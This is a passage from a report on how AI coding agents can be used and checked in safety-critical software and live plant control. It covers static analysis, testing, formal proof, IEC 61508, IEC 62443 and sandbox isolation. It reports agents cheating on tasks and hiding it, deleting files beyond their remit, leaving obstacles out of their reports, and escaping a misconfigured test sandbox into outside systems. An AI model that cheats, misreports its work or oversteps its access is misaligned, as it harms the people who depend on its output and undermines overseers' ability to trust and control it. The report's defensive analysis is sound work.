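| Copilot | 25 |
| Gemini | 32 |
| Meta AI | 67 |

The program with the fewest violations was the only one that didn't compile, so these counts are a poor guide to quality. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 16 were in example code for trying out the checksum functions.

The study used one request and models that are long out of date, so it is weak evidence of how well current agents follow the rules. The more useful result is that ChatGPT corrected a violation when Umer pointed it out. A coding agent can run the analysis tool itself, read the warnings and edit the code to correct violations.

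However, an agent can also reduce the number of warnings without making the code safer. The automotive assistant in *Generation and Verification* comes from staff at Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, a car parts supplier. They compared AI-written code with AUMOVIO's own production code on 822 functions, using simple checkers that look for patterns in the text. The average numbers of violations per function were:

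| Type of rule | Best AI configuration | AUMOVIO's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rules, C | 1.22 | 2.45 |
| Architecture rules, C | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| Coding rules, C++ | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| Architecture rules, C++ | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The AI appears to write much better C than the engineers largely because of how the checkers work. The models add safety checks everywhere, for example to confirm that a memory address is valid before using it. Engineers often leave out a check that another part of the program has already done, but the checkers can't detect this and count a violation. The models' extra checks take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the code will take to run. The study did not test whether any of the generated code compiled or met its requirements.

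Nine of AUMOVIO's developers then volunteered to use the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. Verification was narrowly the most used of its three functions, with four of the ten votes, while generating and editing code got three each. These results come from a survey rather than usage records. The developers also ran the verification function on code that people had written, which is perhaps more informative than the vote count. Only one of the nine said that the assistant's code always followed the rules, so the others did not trust it completely despite its good scores in the comparison.

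Commercial analysis tools do much more than match text patterns, but they have limits. AdaCore cites MISRA C rule 2.2, which no program can check correctly in every case, so a tool will miss some faults and raise false alarms about correct code. AdaCore says false alarms are not a safety issue, which is reasonable when an engineer assesses each one. But an agent told to clear every warning may change code that was already correct. An engineer should review these edits as carefully as any others, and the agent should be able to mark a warning as a suspected false alarm instead of changing the code.

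### Testing

The value of a test depends on where its expected result comes from. A test that presses on a real window edge with 100 newtons would reveal the units mistake, but one that passes the number 100 to the function and expects the window to reverse would not.

Some testing methods need no expected results because they look only for obvious failures. Fuzzing, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It is good at finding memory errors but would never find the units mistake. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this kind of fault a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked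 best. Agents may therefore help find logic bugs, but a model can find the units mistake only if it has the sensor's data sheet or something equivalent.

Companies can use mutation testing, which deliberately puts faults into the code, to measure how sensitive their tests are. For the window, a program might change the limit from 100 to 110 or remove the command to reverse. If the tests catch 188 of 200 such faults, the other 12 show where more tests are needed. This method is good at exposing an agent's weak tests, including those that pass whatever the code does, but it can't show that the original code was right. Tests that require the window to reverse at a raw reading of 100 would catch the change to 110 and still pass the faulty original.

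### Proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If the model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker, a small and verified program, rejects it. But as with the rudder limiter, a proof that the code meets a wrong requirement gives no protection.

#### FORGE

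FORGE, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, uses formal checks to correct AI-written code:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a controller in a restricted form of Java from a list of numbered requirements.
2. Conventional programs translate the code into formal models.
3. Three established tools analyse the models. Dafny checks that each step of the controller does what its contract specifies, FDR4 looks for situations in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever, and Isabelle proves that certain properties hold in every state.
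4. If a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction, and the model revises the code.

Wei and colleagues tried this on programs of 221 to 618 lines for a small ground robot, the safety controller of an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. All 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds, whereas none of 30 single attempts did. In another 15 runs, the model received compiler errors and other early feedback but no results from the three tools. All 15 failed at least one of the tools at the end, so the formal checks caught faults that the earlier ones missed.

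The tools also complemented one another. Dafny and FDR4 accepted an empty final state in the chemical robot's code, but Isabelle could not complete its proof because no operation was available in that state.

FORGE extracts the formal models from the code, so a wrong number in the code will also be wrong in the models. It can detect a requirement that no code implements, but not one that the code implements incorrectly. The window function could therefore pass all the checks and still reverse at 200 newtons. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not proved the models always mean the same as the Java code.

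An early version of FORGE sometimes gave the tools statements that were true whatever the code did. The tools passed these statements without proving anything useful, so the team added a check for them. A company that receives a report marked "verified" should therefore ask for the exact statements that were proved and have an engineer read them.

#### The 123 libraries

Proof is also becoming practical for existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

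OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project in which software converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the programs fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

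According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. They show that each test program would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer has written into the code). This is valuable for a device maker that uses one of these libraries, since memory errors are common and hard to find by testing. But the proofs leave several things uncovered:

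- **Wrong results.** A library that decompresses heart traces could return the wrong trace without crashing.
- **Other uses of the library.** The device may call functions that the fuzz tests never reach, or run several tasks at once.
- **Other hardware.** The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Many devices use a different processor or operating system.
- **Timing.** An answer that arrives too late can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

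The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program, and x86 processors are much more common. Both projects analyse compiled code, so their conclusions don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library conforms to its published specification. Such a proof is much closer to what safety-critical software needs, because it covers what the code does as well as whether it crashes. But it requires a precise specification, which few companies have for their own products.

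#### Who approves the specification?

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company could divide the work of verification. It describes agents that proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. One agent wrote the specification with human guidance. Other agents then wrote the proofs on their own, and the proof checker Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.

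The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than anyone could read. But the proofs depend on only about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. An engineer reading 200 lines an hour could get through those in 130 hours, which is a lot of work but feasible.

For the window, the specification would have to state that one sensor unit represents 2 newtons. Someone has to look this up in the data sheet or measure it, because no proof can establish it. Proof can therefore provide most of the safety argument for a precisely specified function, but the company still needs a competent person to approve the specification and tests on the real equipment to confirm it.

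### Why an agent should not be the only judge of its work

An agent may report that a task is complete when it is not. The safety testing company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average rate over 25 scenarios for each model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of the other models' results:

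| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

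These rates depend on the scenarios, so a company cannot apply them directly to its own work. If they did apply, a team that gave an agent 500 tasks a week could expect about 4 cases of cheating with the best model and about 20 with either Claude model. Even the lowest rate is too high for a company to accept the agent's own report as evidence.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

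A model that rarely cheats can still leave out important information. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. If the file with the window sensor's scale is missing, the agent might assume that one unit is one newton and finish the function without mentioning the assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the engineer would not learn about the mistake from the agent's report, even though every statement in it could be true.

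Software other than the agent should decide whether the agent's work is complete. The build should fail if an input file is missing, and a program that the agent cannot change should compare the list of required tests with the log of those that ran.

### Independence when one model writes the code and the tests

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do many of the checks, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. Having one agent write the code and another write the tests meets the wording of this requirement if each agent counts as a separate author, but the second agent may still overlook the first one's mistakes.

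Let *p* be the probability that the agent misreads a requirement when it writes the code, and *c* the probability that the tests then contain the same misreading. The probability that the mistake gets past the tests is *p* × *c*. Suppose *p* is 2%. If someone else independently writes the tests and also misreads 2% of requirements, *c* is at most 2%, and no more than 1 mistake per 2,500 requirements gets through. If one agent writes both in the same conversation, *c* might be 50%, and 1 per 100 gets through, at least 25 times as many. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why adding tests from the same source does little to help.

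*Generation and Verification* warns of the same risk when the generator and the checker come from one model family, and recommends keeping them separate for test generation as well. There are several ways to do this:

| Who writes the tests | What the tests still share with the code |
|---|---|
| The same agent in the same conversation | The model, its reading of the requirement and any earlier mistake in the conversation |
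| The same model in a new conversation, without access to the code | The model's habits and gaps in knowledge |
| A model from another company, without access to the code | Errors that are common in public code |
| An engineer sets the expected results, and an agent turns them into test programs | Any ambiguity in the requirement itself |

Telling an agent to "act as an independent tester" does not make it independent if it can still read the conversation in which it wrote the code.

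For any function that could injure someone, an engineer should list the expected results before reading the agent's code and keep the list where the agent can't edit it. The engineer doesn't have to write any test code. For a power window, the list could be "80 newtons: keep closing; 100 newtons: reverse; no signal from the sensor: stop". Whoever converts newtons into sensor units for the tests then has to look up the scale, which is likely to expose a scaling mistake in the agent's code. For less critical functions, tests written in a new conversation without access to the code may be enough, provided that mutation testing shows they catch deliberately introduced faults.

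### The competence shadow

The engineer's judgement may also become less independent. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an AI-generated hazard analysis can narrow what safety engineers look for, even if everything in it is correct. For example, if an agent lists 30 ways a car's power window could hurt someone, all involving sensors and motors, an engineer who starts from this list may check every item carefully and never think of a child who kneels on the switch while leaning out.

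Siddique gives four reasons for this effect. The AI's list shapes the engineer's idea of what counts as a hazard. Checking it takes time the engineer could have spent looking for other hazards. Engineers may doubt a hazard the AI did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

Siddique also builds a mathematical model of the effect. It assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. The four effects then reduce the engineer's ability to find the hazards that the AI missed to 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of its previous level. Multiplied together, they leave about 10%:

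0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.68

The engineer and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, compared with the 85% that the engineer would have found alone.

Siddique states that the four values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. A loss of 90% seems too pessimistic. For example, in the model, an engineer who spends 30% of the time looking for new hazards finds only 30% as many, although the most obvious ones usually come to mind early. But with the same starting figures, the AI's draft still makes the result worse if the engineer loses more than about a third of their normal ability. A loss of that size is plausible, especially if managers also cut the time.

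The result also depends on what share of hazards the AI finds. Siddique calculates that it would have to find at least 74% to avoid lowering the quality of the analysis, but the paper's own formula gives 84%. A better model could eventually reach that level, but this would be hard to confirm because Siddique also argues that nobody can know the complete list of hazards before a product is in use. The assumed 85% and 65% are equally hard to check for the same reason.

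Siddique compares this way of working with others, but the published figures assume one engineer in some cases and three in another. Applying the same formulas more consistently gives a fairer comparison:

| Way of working | Engineers | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| The AI writes a draft, and the engineers review it | 1 | 68% |
| | 3 | 73% |
| The AI and the engineers work separately, then combine their lists | 1 | 84% |
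| | 3 | 88% |
| The engineer writes a list, and the AI looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |
| The same, but the engineer has 15% less time and ability falls in proportion | 1 | 81% |

Reviewing the AI's draft is still the worst option. But letting the engineer work first loses its advantage if the company uses the AI as a reason to shorten the engineer's part of the work.

The best evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it did worse by 19 percentage points. The experiment dates from 2023 and did not involve safety engineers, so it supports the general idea but not the size of the effect.

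Having engineers list the hazards they can think of before they open the AI's analysis takes little effort and is sensible even if the effect turns out to be small. A dated copy of their list also gives an assessor evidence of what they contributed. A company could measure the effect using an older product whose hazards it knows from years of incident reports. Half of a group of engineers who don't know the product would start from an AI's draft and the other half from a blank page, and the company would count how many of the known hazards each half found.

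## Commands that reach live equipment

An engineer can test and correct an agent's code before it goes into a product, but a running machine acts on a command at once, leaving no chance to test or correct the command first.

Agents already send commands to live equipment. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which gives agents a common way to operate laboratory and factory devices. The agent uses simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature), and receives a file that lists what it can adjust and which safety limits the software will enforce. Anthropic acknowledges that its models still need expert oversight for this work. When Genentech used the system with protein samples, foam caused errors, and researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the cause was physical rather than a software bug.

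An agent running commands on a boiler might mistake a real rise in pressure for a software fault and filter out the warning. In a laboratory, the same kind of mistake may only ruin a sample.

### Off-line and on-line support tools

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers both the software in a safety-related system and the tools used to develop and configure such a system (IEC, 2010). Its tool classes, T1 to T3, apply only to off-line support tools. An on-line support tool can directly influence the safety-related system while that system is running, so clause 7.4.4.1 of the 2010 edition requires companies to treat the tool as a software element of the system.

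In the example of the boiler with a SIL 3 pressure trip, an agent that edits a copy of the trip's code on an office computer is an off-line tool. If the agent can log in to the running controller and change the noise filter there, it is an on-line tool, and the company has to show that the agent itself meets the requirements for SIL 3 software. Tool qualification is no longer enough, and checking the output doesn't help because the new filter is already in use when the check begins. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, the agent moves from level B1 (development only) to level A1 (part of the safety-related system).

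The definition depends on what a tool can do, so a configuration file containing the controller's password may be enough to make an off-line agent on-line.

The 61508 Association lists three ways to justify using existing software in a safety function:

- **The supplier developed it in compliance with IEC 61508.** As under ISO 26262, this is possible for a harness but not for a current language model.
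- **It is proven in use.** The company needs records of every version, the number of copies running and the faults users reported, and the earlier use must resemble the new one. SIL 3 allows a hundredth of the failure rate of SIL 1, so the three million hours of failure-free use calculated for SIL 1 become 300 million, or about 34,000 years for one copy running continuously.
- **An assessor accepts it despite a development process that did not comply.** The company needs a full specification for the new use, tests and reviews of all parts of the code, and evidence that functions it doesn't need cannot interfere. A language model has countless functions that a boiler doesn't need, and nobody can remove them one by one.

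None of these is realistic for an agent today, so a company that follows IEC 61508 cannot let one change the running trip.

An agent that never edits the trip's code may still affect the trip. If the operator display and the trip run on the same controller, the company has to treat all the software as safety-related unless it can show that the two are sufficiently independent. That independence has to extend to memory and processor time, because a slow display program could otherwise delay the trip. The association's assessment templates also cover programs that configure a device from a separate PC. An agent that uses such a program to raise the trip limit from 10 bar to 12 has changed the safety function without editing its code.

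### AI that corrects faults while the system runs

The 2010 edition also advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Table A.2 in Part 3, which rates techniques for software architecture, marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at those levels and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The technique uses AI to predict faults, correct them and support maintenance during operation.

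A company can still use a "not recommended" technique if it explains its reasons in the safety planning and the assessor agrees.

An agent that noticed a failed pressure sensor and rewrote the running trip to use a different one would fall under both this entry and the table's entry for dynamic reconfiguration, which has the same ratings. Neither would apply if the agent made the correction on an office computer, because engineers could test the new code before loading it.

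The IEC's third-edition draft still has a Table A.2 for software architecture and a clause on support tools. Companies should check the AI entry in the final text before relying on the 2010 rating. The draft's new tool-confidence scheme, Annex H, covers only off-line tools, so it cannot be used to qualify an agent that changes a running system.

### What CISA and its partners recommend

Security agencies have issued two sets of non-binding guidance relevant to commands that reach live equipment. One is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, which together represent seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

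CISA says AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, mainly because models can be unreliable, for example by making up plausible but false information. It also says people remain responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use.

Operators can put an AI system's recommendations through their existing change procedure, but CISA urges caution with systems that directly influence control, because a problem can get worse before operators notice it. If AI updates control logic, the plant should add points at which a person can intervene, for example when a sensor reading passes a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's.

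The first and last pieces of advice seem to conflict only where control logic affects safety, as in the boiler's pressure trip. The stricter advice should apply there. Much control logic, such as the code that sets the speed of a packaging line, has little to do with safety.

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA and four other agencies. The paper advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice rules out any agent that can write to a boiler controller.

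| | CISA, December 2025 | ASD's ACSC, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Language models should almost certainly not make them | Agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| Human responsibility | People are responsible for functional safety and should take part in critical decisions | Designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval |
| Privileges | The plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no permanent way in | The agent has the minimum it needs, gets temporary credentials for high-impact actions and cannot change its own privileges |
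| Fallback | Conventional automation or manual control takes over | The agent stops and asks a person if unsure, and operators can go back to an earlier version |

ASD's ACSC also warns against checking permissions only once, at the start of a session. Suppose a plant lets an agent adjust the boiler's settings during a maintenance shutdown. If the harness checks that permission only when the session opens, the agent can still change the settings after the boiler is running again. The harness should check permission for every request.

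Two of the recommendations need care on live equipment. ASD's ACSC suggests that several agents approve an action of moderate risk, with a person added for high-risk actions, but if the agents share a model, their agreement is weak evidence that the action is safe. The other recommendation is that an agent stop when it is unsure, but the boiler keeps running after the agent stops. If the agent has lowered the water flow but not yet the fuel supply, stopping there could be the worst choice. CISA's fallback suits this case better. The controller could, for example, return to its last approved settings whenever it loses contact with the agent.

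Manual control is a useful fallback only if somebody can still operate the boiler by hand. CISA warns that staff may lose this skill if they rely heavily on AI, so a plant should have them practise regularly.

### Approving changes to plant and hospital networks

An agent that chooses a new setting and applies it seconds later skips the change controls required by IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Part 2-1 is for companies that operate plants. Its 2009 edition requires people who understand both the industrial process and the control system to review a proposed change for its effects on safety and security. The company must also separate duties to avoid conflicts of interest and coordinate these reviews with its process safety procedures. The 2024 edition still requires change control.

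Part 3-2 of the series requires companies to divide their systems into zones and separate safety-related equipment from the rest. If they can't separate it, they must treat the whole zone that contains it as safety-related. An engineer's laptop with an agent on it therefore should not have a standing connection to the zone that contains the boiler trip.

Part 3-3 requires control systems at the highest of its four security levels to support dual approval, in which two people must approve an action that could seriously affect the process. Dual approval only works if the agent cannot use either person's account.

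Hospitals have a similar standard, IEC 80001-1, for networks that connect medical devices. The 2021 edition requires a hospital to manage the risks to safety, effectiveness and security before, during and after it connects a system. Suppose an agent reorganises a hospital's network and moves one ward's heart monitors to a different segment. The monitors still work at the bedside, but their alarms no longer reach the nurses' station. The change may look routine to the IT department, so someone who knows how the ward uses the monitors needs to assess it before the agent makes it.

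The 2010 edition of IEC 80001-1 included the change permit, a document that allows a specified type of routine change without a new risk analysis if the change stays within stated limits. A hospital could use a similar permit for an agent, which might let it restart network connections for printers but not for anything that serves a medical device. The network equipment should enforce that limit.

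### Keeping the agent away from live controls

#### Read-only access

An agent can do much of its useful work without being able to change anything. To find out why a boiler keeps tripping, for example, it needs to read the pressure history, the alarm log and the trip's source code. CISA recommends that plants push such data out of the control network, ideally through a one-way connection, so that the AI system never needs to connect to the plant.

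Reading directly from a controller can disrupt it. Some older controllers slow down or stop when a program requests data too often, and an agent diagnosing a fault might send hundreds of requests a minute. Reading a copy of the data on another computer avoids this problem. The copy may be a few minutes old, but this rarely matters when the agent is investigating a month of false trips.

#### Proposals that a qualified person carries out

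The agent can also propose a change for an engineer to make. A good proposal for the boiler would give the current filter setting, the new one, the evidence for changing it, the expected effect on how quickly the valve closes, and how to undo the change. The engineer checks these against the original data, tries the new setting on a simulator and enters it during a shutdown.

Having the engineer enter the value personally is safer than having them click "approve" on the agent's command. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, most approved clearly dangerous commands. An engineer who enters the value sees the controller's current state and may notice that someone else is working on the boiler. The agent also becomes an off-line tool again, so the company can apply the ordinary T3 requirements to the agent's proposals.

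The protection disappears if the agent prepares a file of 400 settings and the engineer loads it without reading it. The plant should therefore keep proposals small and have a separate program list every difference between the file and the current settings.

An agent can write a script for a recurring job. In tests of the Model Hardware Standard, Claude worked out how to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the result through a camera. It then wrote a script that performs the alignment without the model reasoning about each step. At a plant, the agent could experiment on a simulator, and engineers could review and test the script before using it on real equipment.

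Conventional controllers react within a fraction of a second, much faster than a language model. The agent's advantage is in diagnosing unusual faults, and once the boiler has shut down safely, there is usually time to wait for a person, even at night. Delay matters more when shutting down a process is itself dangerous, but even then engineers can work out the emergency responses in advance and program them into a conventional system.

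#### A protection system the agent cannot alter

Some companies will still want an agent to adjust ordinary settings, such as the boiler's operating temperature. They need a separate protection system that keeps the boiler safe whatever the agent does. It should have its own pressure sensor, controller and fuel valve. The agent must have no access to the protection system, to the computer that engineers use to program it, or to the bypass that disables automatic shutdown during maintenance. Many safety controllers have a key switch that blocks program changes, but it helps only if someone returns it to the locked position after each job.

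Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* summarises when IEC 61508 lets a company treat the ordinary control system as not safety-related. The company has to:

- assume that the control system fails dangerously more than once in 100,000 hours, which is about 11 years
- show that the system achieves whatever rate the company assumes
- identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures
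- keep it separate and independent from the protection system

An agent makes the second condition harder to meet. Suppose the control system lets the pressure rise dangerously once every 11 years, and the SIL 3 trip fails at most once in 1,000 times it is needed. The boiler would then exceed its safe pressure at most once in about 11,000 years. If the agent's mistakes cause a dangerous rise once a year, that limit becomes once in about 1,000 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before.

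By the same arithmetic as for other clean records, the agent would have to run for about three years without causing a dangerous rise to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than one a year. The provider may well have withdrawn the model by then. It is more practical to have a conventional program limit the agent's requests, for example to temperatures between 150 and 170 °C and changes of no more than 2 °C an hour. Engineers can then analyse the worst outcome that any sequence of permitted requests could cause.

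Protection systems also cover only the hazards their designers considered. A pressure trip does not stop an agent from turning off a boiler's water treatment, and the untreated water might corrode the pipes over several months.

### Testing that the isolation works

Engineers often want to try an agent on a simulator before using it at a plant. This is sensible only if the simulator has no connection to the real equipment.

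In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic also found serious faults in the models' behaviour, but believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

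Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

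A plant's simulator is open to the same mistake. Engineers often build one by copying the plant's configuration, which may contain the addresses and passwords of live controllers. Before each session, the plant should:

1. Use the agent's account to try to connect to the live controllers, the plant network and the internet, and confirm that every attempt fails.
2. Search the simulator's files for live addresses and passwords, and remove them.
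3. Change a harmless value on the simulator, such as the text of a label, while someone at the real controller confirms that nothing changes there.
4. Start a monitor that ends the session if it detects any traffic to the plant.

A program can run most of these tests in a few minutes, and should repeat them whenever someone changes the network, because a technician who plugs in one cable to download an update can undo the isolation. If the simulator never needs a connection to the plant, having no cable between them is safer than any firewall setting, and an engineer can check this by looking.

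## Which requirements should apply: four answers and a worked case

Regulators, consultants and software vendors disagree about what a company should have to show before an agent runs commands in safety-critical work. They give four main answers: keep language models out of critical work, check everything the agent produces, validate the agent for one narrow job, or rely only on the conventional software around it.

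### Keep language models out of critical work

The draft Annex 22 takes this position for medicines manufacturing, and CISA and its partner agencies take a similar one on safety decisions in industrial plants.

The best argument for exclusion is that nobody can test an agent enough to rule out rare, severe failures. Exclusion doesn't depend on such tests, and inspectors can easily check it. The controls that would make an agent safe might also take more effort than the agent saves. The EMA asked the experts at its workshop whether guardrails could take so much effort that companies should not use generative AI for certain critical functions. CISA recommends asking whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. Established technology can already hold an oven at a fixed temperature, for example.

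However, people still have to do the work that agents are excluded from, and they make mistakes too. Exclusion can also delay a correction that patients need. The Johner Institute argues that bans and strict interpretations can put patients at risk by depriving them of affordable and innovative devices. The institute sells help with validating these tools, but its argument is sound when a known fault has yet to be fixed. A ban on particular uses, such as changing a live safety function, is therefore easier to defend than a ban on one technology in all critical work.

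### Check everything the agent produces

Aviation's verified-output rule is the clearest example of this approach. ISO 26262 has a similar rule for cars, and the Johner Institute argues for one in medical devices.

The evidence is about the product, so it stays valid when the provider replaces the model. Conventional tools can do some of the checking. With FORGE, which uses formal checks to correct AI-written code, developers never have to read the formal models, but someone still has to specify exactly what the program should do. Wei and colleagues wrote 23, 51 and 81 requirements for their three programs, or about one for every 8 to 12 lines of code, because the existing descriptions were too loose or in the wrong form. Companies in regulated industries have to write requirements anyway, so the extra work may be smaller for them.

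This approach works much better for files than for a command's other effects, because a deleted record leaves nothing to read and live equipment acts before anyone can check.

### Validate the agent for one narrow job

The Johner Institute recommends validating the whole system, including the model and its prompts, for a stated use. Drapeau would go further and test a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task.

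Drapeau compares this with a test that makers of sterile medicines already use. The plant runs its normal filling process with a growth medium in place of the medicine, while the operators work as they would in real production. The test can fail because of an operator's technique even if the room is perfect. Similarly, a good agent may be unsafe if its reviewer approves everything.

The task description has to be specific. Drapeau gives the example of retrieving and summarising closed deviations that may be related to a new one, so that a person can investigate. "Deviation management" is too vague, and finding the root cause of a deviation is a different task that needs different evidence.

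Validation is most useful where nobody can check every result, such as when an agent sorts thousands of complaints. It is less suited to software development, because fixing a single bug can involve editing code, installing packages, deleting files and updating records. By Drapeau's reasoning, testing must also be repeated whenever the reviewer or model version changes.

### Rely only on conventional checks

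A company can also give the model no credit in its safety argument. The argument then has to hold even if the model chooses commands at random, so it depends on permissions, sandboxes, analysis tools and other software that behaves predictably.

Qt's *AI Productivity without Certification Risk* applies this approach to code. Qt sells Axivion, a tool that analyses code without AI. A language model can explain Axivion's findings and suggest corrections, but Axivion analyses every change again before the team integrates it. Qt states that current generative models cannot meet the requirements for tool qualification.

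Engineers can specify, test and qualify a conventional check, and replacing the language model doesn't affect that qualification. But the check finds only the problems it was designed to find. For example, an analysis tool may accept a function that rounds a dose to the wrong unit, because the code breaks no coding rule.

Qt also says on its marketing page that AI tools need no qualification if they only help developers understand the findings. This is too generous, because if the AI convinces an engineer that a real fault is a false alarm, the fault stays in the product. A second person should confirm any decision to dismiss a warning on safety-related code.

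### An invented case: the infusion pump

The following case is fictional. A company makes an infusion pump that can deliver medicine in steps of 0.1 ml an hour, but a bug makes the software round every rate to a whole number. When a nurse sets 1.4 ml an hour for a newborn, the pump delivers 1 ml an hour, about 29% too little. The software is in class C under IEC 62304 because a wrong dose could kill.

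An engineer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent edits the rounding function, runs the tests, deletes old build files, and requests a decimal arithmetic package. It then proposes recording that the tests passed. Some test pumps still deliver slightly too little, and the agent concludes that the adhesive around their flow sensors is too soft. It proposes curing the adhesive at 85 °C instead of 80 °C and, finally, sending the new software to pumps in hospitals.

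Italics in this table mark inferences from the rules. The rest of the risk and evidence columns follows existing requirements or guidance. The last column is entirely judgement, because none of these rules specifies which commands an AI agent may run.

| Command | Where it takes effect | Main rule | Risk class | Evidence needed | May the agent run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source | Files that become part of the pump | IEC 62304 | Class C | Approved change request, detailed design, unit verification, *review by a competent person* | Alone on a separate copy, but a person approves the merge |
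| Run unit tests | Tests that judge the pump | IEC 62304 | Class C, like the code | Acceptance criteria, results for an identified version, *original log from a machine the agent can't change* | Alone |
| Delete a build folder | Temporary files, if the path is right | None specific to files the company can rebuild | *That of the most important file the command could reach* | *Test showing that the agent can't delete anything outside its sandbox* | Alone, in a sandbox |
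| Install a package | Files that become part of the pump | IEC 62304, SOUP clauses | Class C | Requirements for the package, evaluation of its published faults, *exact version from an internal store* | After approval |
| Write a result to a quality record | Quality-system records | ISO 13485 and Part 11 | *Not high process risk if someone checks the original log before release, otherwise high* | Validated record system, access limits, *comparison of the entry with the log* | After approval |
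| Change the oven's set point | Live production equipment | ISO 13485 | High process risk, if the adhesive is essential to safety | Validated oven software, *evidence that the adhesive holds when cured at 85 °C* | Not at all |
| Send an update to hospitals | Pumps that may be treating patients | IEC 62304, and medical device law for the finished pump | Class C | Completed verification, evidence that the finished pump is fit for use, *each hospital's agreement on timing* | Not at all |

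The update is an easy case, because nobody has yet reviewed the fix or validated the pump with it. The build folder, the quality record and the oven are harder.

#### Deleting the build folder

Programmers routinely delete build folders, and the company can recreate the contents from the source code, so the danger is that the agent deletes something else.

Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explaining a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when Codex had full access to the computer and no sandbox. The model tried to set HOME, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

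Human approval would be weak protection here. A person who sees a variable's name in a command can't tell which folder it currently points to, and people approve almost every request anyway. A sandbox that contains only a copy of the project limits the damage whatever the variable points to. The agent can then run the command without approval, which is safer than running it with approval but no sandbox.

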